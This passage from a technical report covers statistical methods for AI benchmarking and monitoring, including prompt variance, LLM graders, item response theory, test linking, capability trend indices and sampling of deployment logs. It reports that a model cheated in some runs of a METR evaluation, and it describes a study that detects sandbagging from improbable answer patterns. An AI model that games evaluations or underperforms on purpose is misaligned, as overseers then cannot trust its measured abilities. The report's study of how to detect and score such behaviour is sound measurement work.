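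The choice of prompt adds another error. Suppose that rewording the instructions typically moves a system's score by 2 points, and the evaluator uses only one wording. With 5,000 tasks and five trials each, the earlier formula would give a standard error of 0.6 points, but the real uncertainty would be about 2.1. Adding tasks would not reduce the prompt's contribution, but averaging over five randomly chosen wordings would reduce it to 0.9. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* shows by simulation that ordinary intervals therefore miss the true value more often as a benchmark grows. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that the same research found typical published standard errors to be 40% to 60% smaller than the true ones.

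### An elicitation protocol

Poor elicitation lowers a score without widening its confidence interval. A model might repeatedly refuse a harmless task, misread the instructions, or give the right answer in a format that the scoring program rejects. The evaluator needs a fixed procedure for finding such problems before measurement begins.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into three non-overlapping sets. The evaluator reads the model's answers to two to five tasks to see how it behaves, then uses a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the tasks, to try out prompts, tools and levels of reasoning effort, recording the reason for each change and its effect. The remaining 20% to 30% stay unseen until the settings are final, and only they count towards the published score.

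This split makes the score from a small benchmark less precise. If only 50 of the 200 tasks in the running example remain for the final measurement, the standard error of generalized accuracy at five trials rises from 2.8 to 5.7 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks in the tuning set usually matters more. Someone with 200 good tasks might tune on 50 and keep 150 for the score, or tune on a similar public benchmark and keep all 200.

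The evaluator should score all the outputs exactly the same way, even if each system gets its own prompts and tools, as GPT-6 Astra did for its higher score. It would also be fair to give every system the same amount of tuning. Otherwise the ranking will partly reflect which system the evaluator worked on longest.

NIST addresses similar issues in AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests released on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance for developers, customers and third-party evaluators. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, notes that the draft treats internet access as an especially important setting because a model with a search engine may look up the answers. The Princeton researchers quote the draft's warning that an analysis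 "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". They want evaluators to measure the effects of these factors by varying the wording, the data format and the reliability of the tools.

### Automatic graders that change their minds

A program can check whether a number is right, but grading an essay or a medical explanation takes judgment, so evaluators increasingly use another language model as the grader. Many assume that the grader will be consistent if they always use the same version and set its temperature to zero.

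Ayyagari, who works at Google, tested this by having four judge models grade the same answers ten times. The judges reversed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, reversed about 5%. Its reversals were concentrated in close cases, and the rate was about 40% on items where its verdict changed at least once.

With Gemini as the judge, these reversals largely averaged out. In a ranking of ten models, the same models made up the top three, top five and so on in all ten runs. But four to six of the nine pairs of adjacent models were too close to separate statistically, mainly because the benchmarks had too few prompts. Rankings from two other judges, both versions of Claude Sonnet, were less stable, and the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs of the same judge.

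Replacing the judge made more difference than running it again. Ayyagari listed 15 expected head-to-head results, such as a newer model beating an older one. Gemini confirmed 12 of them in every run, but only 8 held up under every judge that assessed them. All the judges ran on Google's cloud service and are now old models, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The recommended precautions are cheap, however: grading everything at least five times, publishing how often the verdicts change, and using more than one judge.

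### Checking a grader against people

An automatic grader can be consistent and still be wrong, so the evaluator also has to compare its marks with those of human experts. The evaluator draws a random sample of answers from all the systems under test. Two experts mark each answer independently, without knowing which system wrote it or how the automatic grader marked it, and a third settles their disagreements. How often the two experts agree gives some idea of how much agreement one can reasonably expect from the grader.

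A grader's overall rate of agreement with the experts can be misleading. If 90% of the answers are right, a grader that accepts every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time. The evaluator should instead calculate how often the grader rejects right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

In an invented example, experts mark 400 answers and find 320 right and 80 wrong. The grader accepts 312 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so it agrees with the experts on 93% of the answers but accepts a quarter of the wrong ones. With this grader, a system that is right 90% of the time would still score about 90%, while one that is right 50% of the time would score about 61%. The gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 29, and adding more tasks would not correct this.

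The figure of one in four comes from only 80 wrong answers, so its 95% interval runs from about 17% to 35%. The evaluator can narrow it by sampling more of the answers that the grader rejected or found difficult, and weighting the results to match the full set. The evaluator can then also use the error rates to correct the final score.

The evaluator should calculate them separately for each system, because some language models give higher scores to their own writing. A grader that scores one company's models too generously would distort the ranking even if its average error were small. The experts' sample should exclude answers used to write the grader's instructions, and the evaluator should repeat the check whenever the grader changes or a new kind of system enters the survey.

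## Sharing a large test among systems and comparing results over time

A surveyor with hundreds of good tasks may not be able to afford to run them all on every system. Matrix sampling can reduce the cost by giving each system only part of the test, as NAEP does with pupils. Related methods help measure trends, since the test is rarely identical from one year to the next.

### Dividing the tasks into blocks

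Suppose a surveyor has 600 tasks and wants to test 30 systems. The surveyor sorts the tasks at random into six blocks of 100, labelled A to F, and gives each system two blocks. There are 15 possible pairings, from AB to EF, so each pairing goes to two systems. Every system attempts 200 tasks, ten systems attempt each block, and the survey takes 6,000 runs instead of 18,000.

Giving all 30 systems the same 200 tasks would cost just as much, but the result would depend more on which 200 the surveyor happened to pick. If the tasks' average success rates have a variance of 0.12 and the remaining variance is 0.09, the standard errors of the group's average score under the two designs are

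$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12}{200}+\frac{0.09}{6000}} \approx 0.025 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{\frac{0.12}{600}+\frac{0.09}{6000}} \approx 0.015$$

or 2.5 points with the same 200 tasks for everyone and 1.5 points with the six blocks.

Each system takes two blocks of tasks so that different blocks have systems in common. If each system took only one, a low average on block B could mean either that its tasks were harder than block A's or that the systems assigned to it were weaker.

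### Item response theory

The group average is fair because every system and every task counts equally. A single system's score is harder to interpret, because if the tasks in A and B are easier than those in E and F, a system given AB will outscore an equally good one given EF.

Item response theory (IRT) corrects for this by placing abilities and difficulties on one scale, like the mixed model that NIST tried. Its two-parameter version gives the chance that system *i* solves task *j* as

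$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is 1 unit above difficulty, the chance is 73% with a discrimination of 1 and 88% with a discrimination of 2. A negative discrimination means that weak systems do better on the task than strong ones, which often indicates a wrong answer key.

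Software can estimate all these quantities from an incomplete table of results, but it needs results from enough systems. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted IRT to results from up to 172 AI models on 22 datasets. They found that the two-parameter version predicted answers no better than the simpler Rasch model, which gives every task the same discrimination. They suspected they had too few AI models to estimate the extra parameter well.

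Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, came to a different view using data from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, so they kept it as the second parameter. But their estimates were unstable until they added assumptions that ruled out extreme values. On one benchmark, the 25 most discriminating items in one half of the models kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half without these assumptions, and 68% with them.

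### How NAEP estimates a group without scoring its members

NAEP also uses IRT, but it can't just score every pupil and count how many are proficient, because the large errors in individual scores would distort the count.

Suppose pupils' true abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and "proficient" starts at 1, so 16% of pupils are proficient. If the errors in their scores vary as much as their abilities do, the scores are more spread out than the abilities, and 24% of pupils score above 1. Pulling each score towards the average gives the best guess for each pupil, but these guesses vary less than the true abilities do, and only 8% of them exceed 1.

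NAEP instead uses plausible values. For each pupil, it estimates how likely each level of ability is, given the pupil's answers and background, and draws several values at random from that distribution. A pupil whose ability is best estimated at 0.6 might get plausible values of 0.1, 1.3, 0.5, −0.2 and 1.1. None of these is a usable score for that pupil, but across all pupils the plausible values have the right spread, with about 16% of them above 1.

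The statistician calculates the result once for each set of plausible values and averages the answers. The variance of that average is

$$V = U + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)B$$

where *U* is the variance from sampling pupils, *M* is the number of sets and *B* is the variance of the results between sets. With five sets, a sampling error of 1 point and a standard deviation of 0.6 points between sets, the total standard error is about 1.2 points.

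Jewsbury (2026), in *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments*, objects that the usual procedure for producing plausible values estimates the effects of many background variables, and that small biases in those estimates add up. Jewsbury, who works at the language-learning company Duolingo, prefers to estimate the group's mean and spread directly from the answers. In his tests, which included NAEP mathematics data, group means remained nearly unbiased even when each person answered only one question. This result depends on already knowing the questions' difficulties and on abilities following a bell curve.

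### Why AI systems are not like pupils

Jewsbury gives an approximate standard error for the group mean:

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\theta^2 + 1/(kI)}{N}}$$

Here *σ*<sub>θ</sub> is the standard deviation of ability, *k* is the number of questions each test-taker answers, *I* is the average information in a question and *N* is the number of test-takers. The first term comes from testing only a sample of the population. If a surveyor tests every frontier system, that term disappears and only the measurement error remains.

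The table compares 1,000 pupils sampled from millions with a full set of ten frontier systems. It assumes that the questions suit both groups (*I* is about 0.39) and gives the errors in standard deviations of ability.

| Questions per test-taker | Error for 1,000 sampled pupils | Error for all ten frontier systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.034 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.032 | 0.04 |

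Going from 5 questions to 200 reduces the pupils' error by less than a fifth, which would be a small gain for days of lost lessons, but it reduces the systems' error by more than four-fifths. Models also don't get tired, and a tester can run many copies at once. Each frontier system should therefore take the whole test if the budget allows.

Having few systems also makes it hard to estimate how difficult the tasks are. In simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026), the error in estimated difficulty was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of distinct models, so halving the error took four times as many models. Asking one model the same question repeatedly improves the estimate for that model but does not increase the number of distinct models.

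Many models are also related. Takayama and Shimizu analysed 6,544 model entries on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. On one MMLU subject, models derived from Mistral's models formed a visible group with similar answers. Thirty models from three families therefore provide less information about a task than thirty unrelated models would.

### Where sharing the test still helps

Matrix sampling is most useful when tasks are expensive. If each run cost a hypothetical $50, including an expert's marking, the full 18,000 runs would cost $900,000 and the 6,000 runs in the block design would cost $300,000.

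This design also suits surveys of modified open-weight models, where 150 models might be chosen to represent 2,000 and a precise score for each isn't needed. With the same six blocks, each pair of blocks goes to ten models and each block to 50, which should give a good estimate for the group and reasonable estimates of the tasks' difficulty.

Splitting the test among systems also makes it more secure, because the developer of a closed model would see only 200 of the 600 tasks. This works only if the surveyor gives all of a developer's systems the same pairing. Otherwise, a developer whose three systems got AB, CD and EF would see the whole test.

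### Adaptive testing

The block design assigns tasks without regard to how good a system is. In adaptive testing, the computer uses each answer to decide which task to give next. It starts with a task of medium difficulty, estimates the system's ability from the result, and then picks a task that should reveal the most at that level. The information in a task is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(1 - P_j)$$

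which is highest when the system has an even chance of success. With a discrimination of 1, such a task provides 0.25 units of information, while one that the system solves 95% of the time provides less than 0.05.

The test stops when the standard error of the ability estimate, which is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, is small enough. Reducing it to 0.3 takes about 45 well-matched tasks with a discrimination of 1, or 12 with a discrimination of 2.

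Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, using five benchmarks and results from more than 3,000 open models. They needed up to 90% fewer questions than in the full benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a description continues, 41 of the 5,600 questions were enough to estimate a model's full score with an average error of 2.0 points. On WinoGrande, which tests common sense, 70 questions gave an average error of 4.8 points. With 100 questions chosen at random, the errors were 2.4 and 4.9 points. The adaptive method mostly saved questions without making the scores much more accurate, and an error of nearly 5 points is too large to rank leading models with similar scores.

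A survey of trends also needs difficulty estimates that work for future models. Li and colleagues estimated difficulties using models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. With their strictest stopping rule, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The later models came from the same period of open-model development, so the error could be larger after several years.

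Truong and colleagues report that adaptive testing reduced the number of questions by 53% on average and by up to 86%. Their test-takers were simulated and answered exactly as the Rasch model assumes, so the savings with real AI models may be smaller. Their adaptive test also needed a large bank of questions. On one safety benchmark, it reached its target after 31 questions when drawing from a bank of 5,236, but with a much smaller bank it had still not reached the target after 50.

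On three safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten adaptively chosen items to estimate scores, with errors 18% to 34% lower than for ten random items. With 50 items, however, random samples did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A surveyor who can run a few hundred tasks may therefore gain little from adaptive testing.

Rankings are somewhat easier to estimate than exact scores. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes an adaptive method that used 2% of the full evaluation budget and had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the true ranking, 0.13 better than random sampling. If there are no ties, this means it put about one in eight pairs of models in the wrong order, though the ranking is still useful for a first look at a large market.

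Adaptive testing also affects which tasks leak. Li and colleagues chose each question at random from the five most informative, so any two models had only 11% to 23% of their questions in common. A survey of frontier models would probably have more overlap, because all of them would be given the hardest tasks. The surveyor would have to replace those tasks more often.

### When one scale is too simple

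The form of IRT above gives each system a single ability score, which suits a set of similar programming tasks better than a collection of safety tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models on their eight benchmarks. Three factors explained 77%: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context.

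Two of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and a third rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on the third, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refused more requests of every kind could therefore raise its average safety score while becoming less useful. A surveyor should report separate trends for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

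The same IRT results can help detect some sandbagging. A model that fails easy tasks and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave with extra caution on some or all items because they were being tested. When the instruction covered only some items, checking the pattern of answers detected at least 90% of the altered runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When it covered every item, this check detected only 35%, but comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate detected 84%. The models were following a simple instruction, and a model that hid its behaviour more carefully might escape both checks.

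### Linking two years' tests

An IRT scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances unchanged, so the analyst has to choose a zero, often the average ability of the systems tested. If the analyst sets zero at the average separately each year, the average will be zero every year, however much the systems improve.

Surveyors solve this by including some of the same tasks in both tests. Suppose these shared tasks have a mean difficulty of 0.9 on last year's scale and 0.5 on this year's. The tasks have not changed, so they must look easier because this year's systems are better. Surveyors add 0.4 to all the new abilities and difficulties to put them on the old scale. This year's average ability of 0 becomes 0.4, which is the improvement in average ability since last year.

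If the two scales also have different units, the surveyor has to stretch the new one as well as shift it:

$$\theta_{\text{old scale}} = A\,\theta_{\text{new}} + B, \qquad A = \frac{s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}}}, \qquad B = \bar b_{\text{old}} - A\,\bar b_{\text{new}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the shared tasks' difficulties on each scale. If these are 1.2 and 1.0, *A* is 1.2 and *B* is 0.3, so a system with a new ability of 1 scores 1.5 on the old scale.

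The link adds error. If changes in the shared tasks' difficulty have a standard deviation of 0.5, a link through 40 tasks has a standard error of about 0.08. Errors accumulate when a survey links each year only to the year before, so five links with independent errors of 0.08 would have a combined error of 0.18.

As a precaution, *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) gives more weight to shared tasks that more test-takers have answered and drops any whose estimates have not stabilized.

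### How shared tasks create a false trend

The 0.4-unit improvement could also be entirely false. Suppose this year's systems are no better than last year's, but 10 of the 40 shared tasks have leaked into their training data. Those 10 look 1.6 units easier, while the other 30 keep the same difficulty. The mean difficulty of the shared tasks falls by 10 × 1.6 ÷ 40 = 0.4. The surveyor then adds 0.4 to every ability estimate from this year and reports progress that did not happen.

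Faulty tasks can have the same effect. If the surveyor has corrected errors in last year's answer key for some shared tasks, those tasks will look easier this year. If a website or program that a task depends on has stopped working, the task will look harder, and the surveyor may report a decline.

Plotting each shared task's old difficulty against its new one can reveal leaked tasks. In the leaked example, 30 tasks have the same difficulty as before and 10 have shifted by 1.6. The median change is zero, so a link based on the median would show no progress. This approach fails if most of the shared tasks have leaked, because the tasks that had not leaked would then look like the exceptions. The surveyor should keep the shared tasks secret and replace some of them each year.

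A surveyor could also keep a panel of old open-weight models and run them on the test every year. The models don't change, so if their scores rise, the test or the way of running it has changed. A school survey can't make this check, because last year's nine-year-olds have learned more since then.

The panel has to be tested under the same conditions each time. Takayama and Shimizu had results for 22 models from two public leaderboards that used the same MMLU questions. One recorded whether the model's answer was right, and the other recorded the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The first tended to give higher ability estimates for the same models, and much of the gap seemed to come from the difference in scoring. If a survey had switched from the second method to the first between years, the models would have appeared to improve.

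Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried linking MMLU to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models tested on both. In raw percentages, a 1-point gain on the old test corresponded to about 1.3 points on the new one. After he converted the scores to the logarithmic scale that IRT uses, the ratio was 0.98, consistent with a constant difference between scores on the two tests. His estimates are rough, and he calculated that reliably detecting a 10% departure from this pattern would take about 23 shared models.

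Wrong dates can make even a well-linked series misleading. Truong and colleagues used IRT to compare four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a safety benchmark. They concluded that safety improved from January to June 2023 and had fallen by November. But they dated one version to January 2023 that OpenAI released in January 2024. In order of release, the four scores were 0.79, 0.99, 0.02 and −0.63, so the early improvement was much smaller than they thought, and the decline continued into 2024.

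### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. A task that a system solves 98% of the time provides less than a tenth as much information as one it solves half the time.

IRT can still assign different abilities to systems with scores near the top. On one safety benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gave them abilities ranging from 1.19 to 6.06. These estimates need caution because the differences depend on a handful of failures. If a model passes every item, the formula alone gives no finite estimate, so the result depends on the analyst's assumptions about how abilities are distributed.

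Adding harder tasks is a better solution, if the surveyor adds them before the old ones stop being useful. The surveyor can link the two sets only if some systems have a reasonable chance of both success and failure on each. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a method that generates new tasks near the limit of a system's ability when the shared tasks no longer cover it, and places them on the existing scale.

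### AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is probably the closest thing to a government survey of frontier AI. It draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023 and focuses on leading models released between 2022 and October 2025. Many of the tests are private, including two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions on chemistry and biology. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model. It published mostly aggregated results and said it did not intend to compare particular models or developers, so developers have little to gain or lose from the results.

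The report found rapid progress. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of computer-security task that a model could complete half the time was doubling roughly every eight months, which AISI described as an upper bound on the doubling time. In biology, experts with PhDs got 38% of the marks and the best models scored 60% higher than that, so the models got about 61%.

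AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort to get past one model's safeguards as it did for another model released six months earlier. But it found weaknesses in every system it tested.

Most of the report's charts show the best score so far, which can only stay level or rise. This suits a government that wants to know the most any system can do, but luck inflates the best score, as it does the top score on a leaderboard. Running each task ten times only partly prevents this. The charts also don't show how typical systems on the market perform.

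The software around the model can affect the trend too. In late 2024, the best available agent software raised the average success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40% compared with a basic set-up. If a series of tests switched to better software halfway through, its results would combine this gain with progress in the models.

AISI has since updated its figures, so the original eight-month figure is best treated as historical. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI reported progress on its security tasks above the earlier trend and estimated that one of METR's measures of task length was doubling every 4.2 months.

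### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many public benchmarks into one number. The method comes from a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and treats a whole benchmark much as IRT treats a single task:

$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if a chain of other models connects them.

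On this index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. A later estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024 suggests the pace has stayed fairly steady.

Each model in the index has taken only some of the tests, as in matrix sampling, but nobody assigned those tests at random. Developers choose many of the benchmarks they report, and a contaminated benchmark can raise a model's score on the index. The points also have no meaning outside the index, so a gain of 10 points does not correspond to any fixed amount of extra work that a model can do.

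Past scores can change when Epoch adds data and fits the formula again. One edition gave OpenAI's o1 142.3 points and a later one gave it 142.7. The change is small, but anyone calculating a trend should take all the scores from the same edition.

### METR's time horizon

METR reports capability in hours and minutes, which are easier to understand than index points. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it with a formula close to the one for IRT:

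$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.6 (invented figures) would complete 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be only about 24 minutes, so "two hours" does not mean that it can reliably do two hours' work.

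The time humans take to complete the tasks matters little for ranking the AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fitted a Rasch model, which doesn't use human times, to the results. After rescaling, its ability estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an *R*² of 0.996. But the rescaling determines the length of each AI model's horizon in minutes, and therefore how fast horizons seem to grow.

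METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave different doubling times depending on the starting date:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The choice greatly affects forecasts. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes in this version. Extending that by one year gives 13 hours at the slowest rate in the table and 61 hours at the fastest.

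In March 2026, METR corrected its analysis, lowering its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if it applied only to the last model in a two-year series, it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days. The correction therefore affects claims about a single model more than it affects the trend. AISI and Anthropic have more recently estimated a doubling time of around four months.

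Changing the set of tasks had a larger effect. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 170 tasks in METR's public data for version 1.0 and 228 for version 1.1, with 155 in both. Because the versions share most of their tasks, agreement between them only weakly confirms either one. Costa compared the horizons of seven models in both versions and found that one doubling in version 1.0 corresponded to about 1.2 doublings in version 1.1 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that ratio, a doubling time of 89 days in version 1.1 would be 107 days in version 1.0. He estimated that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models measured in both versions.

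METR is also running out of long tasks. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the longest take a person about 30 hours, and there is no reason to assume that longer tasks would follow the same pattern. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If a hypothetical model solved six of eight very long tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from 41% to 93%, even before accounting for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people.

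GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some runs of METR's June 2026 evaluation, and METR obtained three different horizons depending on how it scored those runs. METR did not consider the figures robust.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model attempts 100 eight-hour tasks. It honestly completes 40, honestly fails 40 and cheats on 20. With the formula above and a *β* of 0.6, the results are:

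| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | 5 hours |
| Leave out | 50% | 8 hours |
| Count as success | 60% | 13 hours |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether the model did the work. But a model that cheated might have been able to finish the task honestly, so this rule can understate its capability. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to pass the test by any means. Excluding the tasks on which the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. A surveyor should choose one rule in advance, apply it to every model and also publish the results under the other two. Otherwise, a rise in cheating could look like a rise or a fall in capability.

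Many discussions of AI progress rely heavily on METR's data. In the public record that Costa assembled, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR. None of his 35 open-weight systems had a METR horizon, so the record could not show whether their horizons were growing at the same rate. He chose the systems himself, and the proportions would differ in another collection. Still, a second organisation with its own long tasks would provide a much better check than another analysis of METR's data.

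### A corrected edition of FrontierMath

Correcting a benchmark can also make later scores not directly comparable with earlier ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a second edition of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest part, Tier 4, went from 50 problems to 43.

When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best system had scored about 5% on the original problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and later solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Correcting the problems could not plausibly explain most of this rise, though it could easily explain a smaller one.

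Suppose a system solves 20 of the original 50 problems, or 40%. The new edition drops seven problems that the system failed and corrects the recorded answers to four others that the system had answered correctly. The same system now scores 24 out of 43, or 56%. A chart connecting the two scores would show a gain of 16 percentage points for a system that had not changed.

Epoch was right to fix the errors, since keeping a faulty test to maintain the trend would only preserve wrong scores. A surveyor can maintain the trend by running several older systems on the new edition and showing both sets of scores, with a clear break between them. If a developer has withdrawn an old model, the surveyor may be able to mark its saved answers against the corrected key, as long as the wording of the problems has not changed.

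## Estimating how often systems fail in actual use

Even carefully linked benchmark scores don't show how often a system fails in actual use. To estimate that, a surveyor has to sample the records that companies keep of real conversations and agent runs.

Methods for estimating how often AI systems fail in actual use are still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-4, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It defines monitoring as any measurement of an AI system after it goes into at least partial use, including whether it works as intended, resists attack and complies with the law. The report describes validated methods as only beginning to emerge, and lists the lack of shared information about data and incidents among the main obstacles.

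### Messages, conversations, users and tasks

The surveyor first has to decide what to count. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, who each have ten conversations a week with ten answers in each. In one week it gives 100 unsafe answers, spread over 40 conversations with 20 users. The failure rate is 0.1% of answers, 0.4% of conversations or 2% of users. All three figures are correct, but a developer who wants to look good will publish the rate per answer because it is the lowest.

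For agents, the failure rate per task is often the most useful measure, because one bad action can ruin a whole task. If an agent takes 200 actions per task, and each action has an independent 0.1% chance of deleting a file it should have kept, about 18% of tasks will include such a deletion.

The choice of unit also affects how to draw the sample. A random draw of messages selects heavy users more often than light ones. To estimate the share of users affected, the surveyor should draw users at random and then read all of their conversations, because reading only some leads to an underestimate. If one of a user's ten conversations was unsafe and the surveyor reads three at random, there is a 70% chance of missing it.

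The usage log is the sampling frame, and it usually has gaps. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Although they work at OpenAI and had direct access to its records, they excluded users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, temporary chats, business accounts, API requests, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Their failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the models fail in excluded uses, such as a law firm uploading contracts.

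### Oversampling suspicious conversations

If failures are rare, most of the conversations in a simple random sample will be harmless. Surveyors can find more failures by using an automatic risk score to oversample suspicious conversations, then weighting the results to match the full log. In this invented example, a company has a million conversations and can afford to review 2,000:

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Failures found | Conversations each review represents |
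|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Other | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 |

The estimated number of failures is 200 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 2,990, or about 0.3% of all conversations. Without the weights, the surveyor would report 201 failures in 2,000 reviews, or 10%.

A simple random sample of 2,000 would have found only about six failures. But oversampling improves precision much less than the difference in failure counts suggests, because the single failure in the second group accounts for a third of the estimated total. With two failures there, the estimate would have been 0.4%. The standard error is 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.12 for a simple random sample. Moving 800 reviews from the suspicious group to the other one would reduce the standard error to 0.08.

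Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has run daily for more than a year. They define prevalence as the share of views that went to content breaking a particular policy, so an image with a million views counts a million times as much as an image with one. The chance of selecting an item is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. A small constant added to every score keeps low-scoring items from dropping out of the sample altogether. A language model then labels each selected item, and the estimate is

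$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

where *C* is the item's number of views, *Y* is 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if not, and *p* is its chance of selection in each draw. Dividing by *p* removes the effect of oversampling.

In three policy areas, samples drawn with the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. In a simulation, using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrated the sample heavily on the riskiest items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score unchanged. With a less accurate score, the estimates were less precise but still nearly unbiased.

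Pinterest's violation rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting those reports would not have been an adequate substitute. The company uses the labels only for measurement, not to act against content or users. It also keeps the actual rates secret, so outsiders can check only the method.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A surveyor with thousands of conversations to review will probably, like Pinterest, use a language model as the grader. Two figures describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag.

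Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and flags 1.5% of conversations (all invented figures). It wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, so the flagged share *q* includes both real failures and false alarms:

$$q = r\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{q - f}{r - f} = \frac{0.015 - 0.01}{0.90 - 0.01} \approx 0.0056$$

where *θ* is the true failure rate, *r* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The true rate is about 0.56%, little more than a third of the flagged share. Out of 100,000 conversations, about 562 are failures and the grader catches 506 of them. It also flags 994 of the 99,438 harmless ones. About two-thirds of its 1,500 flags are therefore false.

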